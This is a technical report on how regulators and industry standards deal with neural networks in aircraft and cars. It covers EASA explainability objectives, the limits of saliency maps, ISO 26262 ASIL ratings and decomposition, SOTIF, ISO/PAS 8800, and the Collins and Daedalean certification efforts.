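Engineers can also use machine learning during development and leave the learned component out of the aircraft. They train a model, turn what it has learned into a rule, a table or an ordinary controller, and certify the result as a designed component. For the wheels-up alarm, a learning algorithm could search the recordings for the height that best separates the approaches where pilots wanted an alarm from the rest. If it found 504 feet, an engineer could write 500 into the requirements and a programmer could write the one-line rule. Reviewers would judge the rule, and gaps in the recordings would matter only if they had led the engineer to choose a bad rule. The learning software wouldn't need to be qualified under DO-178C, provided people fully check what it produced.

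A network could suggest the settings of a conventional autopilot in the same way, and engineers would check those settings for stability as if a person had chosen them. Collision avoidance already divides the work like this, but with optimisation instead of learning. According to *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, the ACAS X family makes its decisions from large numeric tables, so the difficult computation is done on the ground. The ACAS Xu networks, however, put a learned component in the aircraft.

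Developers can also make a network behave like a table. Cofer suggests rounding the inputs of simple systems to values in the training data, so that the network receives only inputs its developers have tried. If the wheels-up system rounded every height down to a multiple of 100 feet, it would have only 1,002 possible inputs up to 50,000 feet, and engineers could check every answer.

A table of all possible inputs does not work for the taxiing camera. Each image contains 216,000 numbers, and even if each number had only two possible values, the number of table entries would be about 65,000 digits long. The engineers would have to put the network itself in the aircraft, with a monitor to contain it.

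## Whether explaining a network counts as certification evidence

A monitor limits the harm a network can do even if nobody knows how the network reaches its answers. If engineers could also read a trained network the way a reviewer reads source code, they could compare it with the requirements and recover much of the evidence lost when a network is trained instead of written by hand.

### Reading the whole of a small network

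The wheels-up network is small enough to read completely. Working through its formulas for every height and both wheel positions gives three rules. The alarm sounds when:

- the wheels are up and the aircraft is below 504 feet;
- the wheels are up and the aircraft is above about 2,570 feet;
- the wheels are down and the aircraft is above about 2,860 feet.

A reviewer could use this list as evidence. The first rule traces to the requirement, though it is off by four feet. The other two trace to no requirement, so they are unintended behaviour. Testers would also know to test on either side of each of the three heights.

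### What EASA asks an applicant to explain

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes developers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want to know the inner workings in detail, from end users (pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers), who want information they can use while they work.

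| Objectives | Audience | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Developers, certifiers, investigators | List who needs explanations and why, and document the methods that provide them |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | The same | Give a level of confidence in the outputs, and monitor inputs, outputs and confidence against set limits |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | The same | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
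| EXP-10 to EXP-14 | End users | Decide which outputs need explaining, and make the explanations clear, relevant and suitably detailed |
| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | End users | Choose when explanations appear, and give more detail on request |
| EXP-17 | End users | Ensure that the explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | End users | Train people to handle warnings from the monitors, and tell them about unsafe operating conditions |

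In the first group, only EXP-01 to EXP-03 concern why a network gives its answers. The monitors and recorders would work equally well with a network that nobody understands. For example, EASA wants accident investigators to have enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, but they would still have to work out why the network produced those outputs.

EASA expects explanations for developers and certifiers to at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias left in the trained model, and help show that unintended behaviours are absent. The last goal is the most demanding, and traceability and coverage serve the same purpose in hand-written code. EASA points to CoDANN II, its second project with Daedalean, for possible methods, but calls this material illustrative. It also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite, so an applicant can't offer explanations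 in place of test results.

Pilots need less explanation. For systems at AI level 1A, existing cockpit design guidance is enough, so a wheels-up alarm would need no special explanation, but a system that recommends abandoning a landing would. In EASA's own example, a system that can lower the undercarriage must inform the crew first, because lowering it affects the aircraft's performance. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens, and the explanation can come afterwards. A pilot who acts on a plausible but wrong explanation may be worse off than one who received none. The explanation also has to be valid, but Issue 2 suggests no way of showing this.

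EASA accepts that applicants will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. Under objective SRM-01, the applicant reviews all its planned learning assurance and explainability work and decides whether the gaps leave a risk that needs another layer of protection. Systems with more authority or more critical functions are more likely to need one. If the applicant decides that a layer is needed, SRM-02 requires it. The layer could be a monitor with a conventional backup or, where suitable, a switch that lets the user turn the function off, but it can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics work.

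EASA has announced few changes to this scheme since 2024. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability and safety risk mitigation among the elements of the 2025 proposal. EASA's slides on the proposal show an ethics objective about interaction with AI moving into the explainability group. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA describes explainability as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. An applicant could supply most of that information without knowing what any of the network's weights do.

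EASA's announcement of the June 2026 draft does not mention explainability, but the draft's extension to AI level 3 changes who needs explanations. Issue 2 anticipated that someone supervising a level 3A system would need enough explanation to override it, whereas a level 3B system has no end user who needs one. At level 3B, the only explanations still needed are those for developers, certifiers and investigators, which are the hardest to provide.

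### How much explanation a traffic detector needs

Cima and colleagues considered this question for a network that finds other aircraft in camera images. They argue that learning assurance itself explains the system as a whole, although they consider it infeasible to explain millions of weights comprehensibly. The data determine what the network does, and the training process and the statistical limits on error explain why engineers can expect it to work on new images. Cima and colleagues add that this is a stronger explanation than anyone has for complex human decisions.

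Learning assurance explains a network only in a loose sense. It can explain why engineers expect few errors, but not why Daedalean's network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Comparing networks with human pilots is fairer, since authorities license pilots by testing them, not by inspecting their brains. EASA mentions licensing AI systems as a distant possibility.

Cima and colleagues therefore give explanation methods two narrower roles, checking that the training data match the conditions in which the network will work and explaining particular outputs to developers, certifiers, pilots and investigators. An enlarged picture of the detected aircraft clearly shows a pilot that the detection is right. The display could also use colour to distinguish positions the network detected from those the tracking software extrapolated.

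A missed aircraft is much harder to explain, because there is nothing to enlarge. It is also the more dangerous error. If the system fails without warning while another aircraft poses a threat, the project's hazard assessment rates the failure as hazardous when the system advises a pilot and catastrophic when the aircraft flies itself.

The wheels-up network has the same difficulty. A common way to explain an output is to change one input at a time and see how far the score moves:

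| Height, wheels up | Score | Score if 100 feet higher | Score if the wheels were down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | 0.81 | 0.41 | −0.30 |
| 1,000 feet | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 feet | 3.12 | 3.16 | 3.00 |

At 300 feet, changing either input affects the score, as it should. At 10,000 feet, lowering the wheels hardly changes the score, so an engineer could see that the alarm has little to do with the wheels. But the engineer would have to think of trying 10,000 feet, and an ordinary test at that height already finds the fault. At 1,000 feet, the network correctly gives no alarm and neither change has any effect, so the method reveals nothing.

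### Saliency maps

For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. One way to make such a map is to slide a blank rectangle across the picture and record how much the network's confidence drops at each position. Other methods calculate each pixel's influence from the weights.

Saliency maps can reveal real faults. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and other researchers trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves, and a saliency map showed that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background. But they had chosen the training pictures to produce this flaw, so they knew what to look for.

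Cima and colleagues describe sanity checks for saliency methods that Julius Adebayo and others published in 2018. One check replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the saliency map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Another retrains the network on shuffled labels, and a third compares the map with the output of a simple program that finds edges. The popular methods plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the checks. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps looked convincing but revealed little about the network. In another example, from Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the map explaining why a picture showed a husky looked much like the map explaining why the same picture showed a flute.

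Later results are more troubling for certification because they concern unexpected faults. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted flaws in the data, such as a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal a flaw to someone who didn't know what it was. The explanation methods were ineffective, and some also made networks without such a flaw look suspect.

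Because of the 2018 checks, Cima and colleagues, whose project ended in 2021, had already advised engineers to set requirements before choosing an explanation method. They say the maps should depend on the trained weights and on the link between images and labels, and should not use the correct answer. They also suggest that a map should be brightest around the object. This last requirement is risky because a method that always highlighted the aircraft would meet it, and would hide that a network was recognising aircraft by the sky around them.

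Other techniques have similar limits. Engineers can display a network's filters, the small patterns of weights it compares with each part of an image, but doing this for the fifth layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, would take about 98,000 tiny pictures. They can also generate an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, but many different images may do so, and researchers tend to publish the ones that look meaningful. A sensible-looking image is therefore weak evidence that a network works, though a strange one is a good reason to investigate it. Cima and colleagues consider such methods useful for uncovering faulty behaviour but warn that they can create false confidence.

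### Identifying the computations

Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious. Researchers try to work out what each part of a network computes and how the results combine, as we can by hand for the two units of the wheels-up network. They have come closest with small networks and well-defined tasks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and found that it had learned to use sines and cosines.

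Attempts to explain large networks have had only partial success. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between a language model's prompt and its answer. Its researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A network for an aircraft would be far smaller than a language model and might be easier to explain, but the taxiing network has more than two million weights, compared with nine in the wheels-up network.

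The share of behaviour explained can also mislead. If engineers had worked out only unit 1 of the wheels-up network, they would conclude that the alarm sounds below 504 feet with the wheels up. This account would match the network on every recorded approach, because unit 2 never switches on below 1,857 feet. The engineers could claim to have explained 100% of the behaviour in their data while missing both faulty rules.

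How much a partial account is worth depends on the certification question:

- Traceability: researchers might find the weights that respond to rotors, but the requirement says only "detect aircraft". Engineers could add a requirement about rotors and have the safety team review it, as DO-178C expects for derived requirements. They would then be writing requirements from the finished network, which invites the error Hayhurst described in testers who work from the code.
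- Coverage: a list of the network's computations would give testers something more meaningful to exercise than individual units. Any computation missing from the list would go untested.
- Unintended behaviour: a partial account can reveal a fault, but only a complete one can show that there are no others.

EASA's list of anticipated methods does not include mechanistic interpretability. Daedalean discussed the older techniques with a certifier in CoDANN II, which was joint research and not an application for approval. A disclaimer in the project's report rules out any expectation about future certification.

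### Models people can read from the start

Rudin argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched a network on every input could replace it, while one that doesn't always match is wrong somewhere, and its user can't tell where. For the wheels-up network, the explanation based on unit 1 fails above 2,570 feet. The three rules always match the network, so engineers could install them in its place after deleting the two unwanted ones.

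She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when each input is meaningful on its own. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts have used.

Rudin's case for readable models is weaker for camera images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Cima and colleagues set readable models aside because they assumed, without testing, that such models could not reach the required performance. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, or prototypes, which people can look at. In a 2019 experiment on photographs of birds, these networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. Such a loss would be hard to accept in an aircraft, where measured accuracy is the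 main evidence. Cima and colleagues also point out that a prototype network is still a neural network, so a person can't work through its calculation by hand.

Rudin's argument therefore applies best to functions with a few meaningful inputs, such as heights, speeds and positions. But software for these functions can be hard to read even when people design it. Cima and colleagues think collision-avoidance tables generated by optimisation may need explaining too. An engineer can look up any entry in the ACAS Xu table, but no one can read 2 gigabytes of advice and say why each entry is there.

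## Neural networks under the automotive functional-safety standards

Readable models suit functions with a few meaningful inputs, but a car that brakes for pedestrians has to detect them in camera images, and engineers usually use a neural network for that. Three documents from ISO, the international standards organisation, describe the evidence the carmaker needs. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI.

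### How a hazard gets its ASIL

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction, combine each with a driving situation, and rate the result on three scales.

| Scale | What engineers judge | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries) |
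| Exposure | How often the car is in that situation | E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently) |
| Controllability | Whether an average driver could prevent the harm | C0 (easily) to C3 (hardly ever) |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains how engineers add the three ratings to get an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the highest grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL and the carmaker's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

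In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) analysed the two main hazards of automatic emergency braking for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system they built in a simulator. If the system misses a pedestrian, the result can be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for no reason, known as ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. They rated both hazards in words, not numbers.

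| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost braking with another car close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| Missed pedestrian, driver watching the road | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | B |
| Missed pedestrian, nobody watching the road | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |

An unnecessary stop can therefore need more evidence than a missed pedestrian. The second row is rated only ASIL B because the engineers assume that the driver will react, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) points out that this assumption weakens as cars do more of the driving, and that some systems then move to higher ASILs.

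The ratings take judgement that language models have not yet mastered. *SAFARI* (2026) tests them on this kind of analysis and compares them with crude fixed rules, such as rating severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules beat 12 of 18 model configurations on severity and 13 on controllability, though all the models did better on exposure.

### Which software methods survive

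Each safety requirement inherits the ASIL of the hazard it addresses. The ASIL then determines how strongly Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, recommends each of its methods. The part on handling errors looks like this:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a calculation | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation, or giving up less important functions first | + | + | ++ | ++ |
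| Independent parallel software | o | o | + | ++ |
| Error-correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation either way.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the 75 software methods in Part 6 to see which would work for a trained model. They assumed that people would still program the architecture and that only individual units would be learned. That left 34 unit-level methods, about 40% of which did not apply at all.

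| Result | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as they are | Testing boundary values, guessing likely errors, injecting faults | Testers need only inputs and outputs, or can break links and change weights at random |
| Usable if adapted | Walk-throughs, in which reviewers go through the code step by step | Reviewers cannot follow a network's weights as they follow code |
| Not usable | Coding rules, such as never using one variable name for two purposes | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to these rules |

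Many of the methods that still applied were highly recommended, but mostly at the lower ASILs.

The 40% figure alone is weak evidence about safety. Breaking a rule about variable names doesn't make a network less safe, because that rule exists to help people spot bugs in code. Salay and colleagues therefore wanted the standard to describe the purpose of each method and let developers find a suitable equivalent.

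A later analysis came closer to the real difficulty. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, calculated how much of the standard's checking survives without a specification, or without an implementation that people can read. They gave each method a weight of 2 if highly recommended and 1 if recommended, and then calculated, for each ASIL:

share remaining = total weight of usable methods ÷ total weight of all methods

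The averages over the four ASILs were:

| What the engineers have | Verification, such as reviews and analysis | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| A readable implementation but no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification but no readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, so only methods that require neither will work for it. That leaves at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods.

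Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard could require ordinary programming wherever engineers can fully specify a function. For other functions, engineers can often write a partial specification, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use it to discard false detections. Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data alone would ever make errors rare enough for high ASILs, so they also called for fault tolerance. They advised against training one network to do everything from camera to steering, because such a system has no stable parts for engineers to check separately.

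### Splitting a requirement between redundant parts

Engineers can reduce the ASIL of a part through ASIL decomposition. They give the same safety requirement to two independent parts, each able to meet it alone, and divide the ASIL between them. Both parts can receive a lower ASIL, or one can keep the original ASIL while the other needs only quality management.

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
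|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, each split adds up to the original grade.

Suppose a car brakes only when both a camera network and a conventional radar program report an obstacle. Ghost braking happens only if both report an obstacle that isn't there, so the engineers can split the ASIL D requirement for preventing it into B + B. But the car fails to brake for a pedestrian if either one misses the pedestrian. There is no redundancy against that hazard, so both parts inherit its full grade. With an attentive driver that grade is B, so the network needs only ASIL B overall. If nobody is watching the road, the grade is D, and both the network and the radar program need ASIL D.

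The engineers could let either part trigger the brakes, but that would only trade one hazard for the other. With three parts and a majority vote, the system can tolerate one wrong answer in either direction. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes three or more redundant components that differ in their inputs, models, training data and development teams. Its survey found no method other than decomposition for lowering a learned component's ASIL once the hazard analysis is finished.

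Decomposition is valid only if the parts are independent. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) therefore also covers the analysis of failures with a shared cause. Two networks trained on the same images could easily have such failures. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have shown that a system can verify the independence and diversity of its redundant parts while the car is running.

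Aviation rules are stricter with neural networks than automotive rules. EASA does not let an item inside a machine-learning constituent have a lower assurance level than the constituent, and it accepts no such constituent above level C. ISO 26262 has no such ceiling, and a carmaker may give the network a low grade if another part compensates. A split into D + QM resembles run-time assurance, with the network as the QM part and the monitor as the D part. In a B + B split, neither part has the full grade, so the safety argument depends much more on the two parts being independent.

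### Harm without a malfunction

A network might never recognise people in wheelchairs because none appeared in its training images, even though the computer works and the code multiplies the weights correctly. Nothing has malfunctioned, so this is a failure of nominal performance, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes from its scope. An engineer who applied only ISO 26262, the standard to which Part 3 belongs, could find every hardware fault and coding error and still approve this network.

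ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards caused by the limits of sensors and algorithms and by reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups, shown here with illustrative examples.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in clear daylight and the car brakes | A low sun shines into the camera and tests show that the network misses people |
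| Unknown | An unusual scene that nobody has tested, which the network handles correctly | An unusual scene that nobody has tested, which the network gets wrong |

Daedalean's traffic cone belonged in the bottom-right group until someone noticed that the network took it for a helicopter.

Engineers try to shrink the hazardous groups. They look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and verify how the system behaves in them. During validation, they search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed, and each one they find becomes known. They then improve the system or restrict its use, for example by switching it off when the camera faces the sun. They repeat this until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

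An acceptance criterion can be a number, such as a limit on crashes of a given severity per kilometre. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) shows how to apply such a limit to a particular set of conditions:

P(miss in low sun) = P(crossing in low sun) × P(miss, given a crossing in low sun)

Suppose a car meets a pedestrian crossing in low sun once every 100,000 kilometres, and the carmaker will accept one such miss in 100 million kilometres. The system may then miss one in 1,000 of these crossings. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent test crossings in low sun without a miss, which a test team could do. No equivalent calculation exists for unknown scenarios, because nobody knows what they are or how often they occur. For those, the carmaker has to drive or simulate long distances, and the lower the acceptable failure rate, the longer the distance.

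SOTIF suits perception errors much better than ISO 26262 does, because engineers can study when the network is wrong without first finding a broken part. It helps less with building the network. Salay and Czarnecki noted that SOTIF deals with performance limits mainly at the hazard and vehicle levels and has no counterpart to the software methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), partly to fill this gap. It covers AI systems in production road vehicles, whatever the AI method or vehicle function, including systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes another, a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The researchers used ISO 26262 for the conventional parts and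 ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI system, and did not need ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

The developer first refines the requirements that the vehicle's engineers have assigned to the AI system into AI safety requirements. These define the input space, limit particular kinds of output error, and set metrics with thresholds. For a pedestrian detector, a requirement to brake in time could become a maximum miss rate at each distance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that weaknesses found in operation should also inform the AI safety requirements.

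Data then go through their own life cycle. The developer analyses how faults in a dataset could cause harm, writes requirements for it, designs and builds it, verifies and validates it, and maintains it as roads and vehicles change. EASA's data management objectives cover many of the same steps.

Verification begins with tests of the AI component and continues after the developer integrates it with the rest of the system. The document discusses the choice between virtual and physical tests. This stage ends with a safety validation of the AI system. A separate safety analysis then examines the test failures, among other things.

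The assurance argument, which other standards call a safety case, uses the collected evidence to explain why the AI system is safe enough in its context. It combines numerical targets with qualitative reasons. The developer has to evaluate the argument as well as the evidence.

Once cars are on the road, the developer collects field data, assesses any new risk and decides on countermeasures. A retrained network needs new validation and approval before it replaces the old one. The developer also has to re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically, because a change in the world can undermine it even if the network stays the same.

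ISO leaves the most difficult decisions to the developer. According to the introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for the document to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document instead offers principles for building a safety argument for each project, and it leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle's engineers. Two carmakers could therefore both follow it and choose quite different miss rates. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publishing it.

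### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI and functional safety for any industry. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing safety standards can deal with it:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology under existing standards.
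- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that close the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

It also classifies how a system uses AI. At usage level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, developers use AI only to build such a system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI is isolated and has no effect on the safety function. Class III technology is acceptable only at level D, while Class II technology needs additional requirements at the other levels.

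Parts of one system can belong to different classes. The software library that runs a network may be Class I, because programmers wrote it, while the trained model is Class II or III. Parameters that engineers chose by hand usually belong in Class I. Learned parameters can also belong there if engineers extract them, understand them and check them as engineering knowledge. The three rules extracted from the wheels-up network qualify, but the millions of weights in a pedestrian detector do not.

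The report describes options but sets no requirements. The specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to follow it, and ISO/IEC registered the project for its first part in May 2024. That part will contain requirements for developers to use alongside their own industry's safety standard, according to DIN, the German standards body. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance.

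### A worked argument for a pedestrian detector

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK in 2022, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building such cases, which has six stages and requires 34 pieces of evidence. The stages run from scope and requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, much like those in the ISO document.

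The pedestrian braking system is limited to a very small operational design domain. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar detects objects in the car's path, the YOLOv5 network detects pedestrians in the camera image, and a second network rejects images unlike the training data. The system brakes with full force if the recognition component confirms a pedestrian.

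The top requirement is that the system brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From the "if", the engineers derived a requirement to recognise pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below four seconds. From the "only if", they derived a requirement to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. They then set these targets for the recognition component:

| Property | Target |
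|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False detections within 80 metres | At most 0.1% per image |
| Runs of five images at ten images a second | In 99% of runs, at most one image misses a pedestrian |
| Position error within 80 metres | At most 50 cm |
| Speed | At least ten images a second |

At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which explains the 80-metre range. The target for runs of images is stricter than the 7% limit on misses. If a network missed 7% of pedestrians at random, about 4% of its runs would contain two or more misses, but the target allows only 1%. To meet the target, the network could miss only about 3% of pedestrians.

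The target for false detections may be less strict than it looks. A four-second approach to a harmless object produces 40 images, so if errors were independent, about one approach in 25 would include a false detection. If a single detection were enough to trigger the brakes, that rate would be far too high for a hazard with such low controllability.

Borg and colleagues found that even a component with such a small scope needed a large safety case. They warned that using synthetic images limited the value of the examples without pedestrians in particular. They also warned against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case shows how to connect requirements, data and tests, but its evidence comes from a simulator.

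Its numbers are also only weakly linked to risk on the road. The engineers took the 93% accuracy figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in tests that it worked for SMIRK. They did not calculate it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries.

### Criticism from 2025 and 2026

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 has the same gap. Developers are supposed to receive performance targets that other engineers have derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. For Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary, the paper finds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not provide this derivation. A developer can therefore meet every target in the assurance argument without knowing how safe the car is. The paper proposes statistical methods for both learned and hand-written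 components, with extra care for problems such as overfitting.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of language models in vehicles and builds a safety argument around the hazard of delayed steering, since a model can give a good answer too late. The paper finds the existing solutions under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for such systems. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people want. Carmakers may buy a language model that another company trained for general use, so some of the evidence about its training would have to come from that supplier.

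## Neural networks that have been put forward for approval in aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800 lets carmakers choose their own performance targets, but in aviation the applicant has to agree on its evidence with the authority. Most of what is public about that process comes from two projects. Collins Aerospace reached an agreement with the FAA on a network that suggests cruising altitudes. Daedalean applied in 2021 to certify a network that detects other aircraft, and as of late 2026 there was no public sign of a certificate.

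### Collins's cruise-level network

An airliner's most fuel-efficient altitude depends on its weight, the temperature and the wind. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needed far more computing.

The function is at level D because it only advises the pilots, who can ignore it. Collins chose it partly for that reason. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins told a business aviation conference that the function was not a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path, which took more than a year of direct work with the FAA.

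Collins opened the issue-paper process with a white paper on the network, which included test results for accuracy and reliability. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, don't explain what part, if any, the old algorithm played in the tests, but it could have made them much easier. If the algorithm took a tenth of a second to calculate one altitude, a hundred computers could produce 100 million answers in about 28 hours, and the engineers could compare the network's output with every one. If they drew the flight conditions at random, in the proportions that occur in service, and the network never exceeded its error tolerance, they could say with 95% confidence that it exceeds the tolerance less than three times in 100 million. Testing a camera network on that scale would be much harder, because people have to collect and label every test image.

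The FAA then approved an issue paper, under special project number SP06883WI-Q, that records how Collins may show compliance for this network. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The issue paper is an agreement about evidence, and a manufacturer still needs the FAA's authorisation to produce equipment under a technical standard order and separate approval to install it in an aircraft. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues mention either step for the cruise-level network, or an aircraft that uses it in service.

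Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project showed novel machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". That is true of this kind of algorithm at level D, where Collins did not need a substitute for DO-178C's low-level requirements.

### PilotEye

Daedalean developed PilotEye with Avidyne, an American avionics maker, for small aircraft whose pilots avoid collisions mainly by looking out of the window. A camera films the view ahead, neural networks search the images for birds, parachutes and other aircraft, including gliders, and the system alerts the pilot. Many gliders carry no transmitter that would show them on a cockpit traffic display, so a camera may be the only equipment on board that can detect them.

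As an illustration, a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan, three kilometres away, would be about 13 pixels wide in a camera image that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. If that aircraft and the one carrying the camera are flying towards each other at 50 metres per second each, they will meet in 30 seconds. Nobody knows how to write a rule that distinguishes an aircraft that small from a bird or a scrap of cloud, so there is no older algorithm to check the network against.

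Daedalean and Avidyne aimed for level C. This looks low compared with the hazard assessment in Daedalean's second research project with EASA, which rated an undetected failure as hazardous when the system advises a pilot. In a large aircraft, a hazardous failure calls for level B. FAA guidance for the smallest aeroplanes allows level C for the same class of failure, and PilotEye also supplements the pilot's lookout and any traffic equipment on board. The companies have not published the assessment behind their choice. If it required level B, the network would exceed EASA's ceiling.

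The evidence follows the learning assurance process that Daedalean worked out with EASA. The company collected video on flights over different regions and used it to train the networks in its laboratories. The networks do not change in service. Daedalean had also tried the process on landing guidance in a joint project with the FAA, which reported the results in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021). One aim was to test whether learning assurance could satisfy the intent of the FAA's rules. According to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*, the system detected a runway that was not in its training set from almost 5 kilometres away. This is encouraging, but one success on one new runway is consistent, at 95% confidence, with failing on up to 95% of new runways.

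Data for traffic detection is best counted in encounters with other aircraft. Iris Automation, which developed a rival camera system for drones, flew more than 17,000 encounters to train its software, according to Jon Damush, whose company uAvionix now works on the technology. If a developer kept 17,000 independent encounters for testing and the network missed none, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1 in 5,700.

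### Five years without a certificate

Daedalean says it applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an already approved aircraft type. Four months later, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued a Certification Review Item. Unlike Collins's issue paper, which recorded an agreement at the end of negotiations, Daedalean's came at the start, when the authority states what it thinks the problem is.

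The expected date of approval then kept moving:

- Daedalean's roadmap, which dates from after April 2022, gives 2023 for traffic detection. It gives the same year for landing guidance as a pilot's assistant, and 2024 for an emergency landing system at level B.
- AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022) also reported that Avidyne expected certification in 2023.
- Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave early 2025.
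- AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, an account of the company's work from June 2025, gave the end of 2025.

In July 2022 the certificate was expected in five to 17 months, and three years later it was still expected to take about six more. Meanwhile, EASA had decided in 2024 not to accept neural networks at level B, the landing system's level, for the time being.

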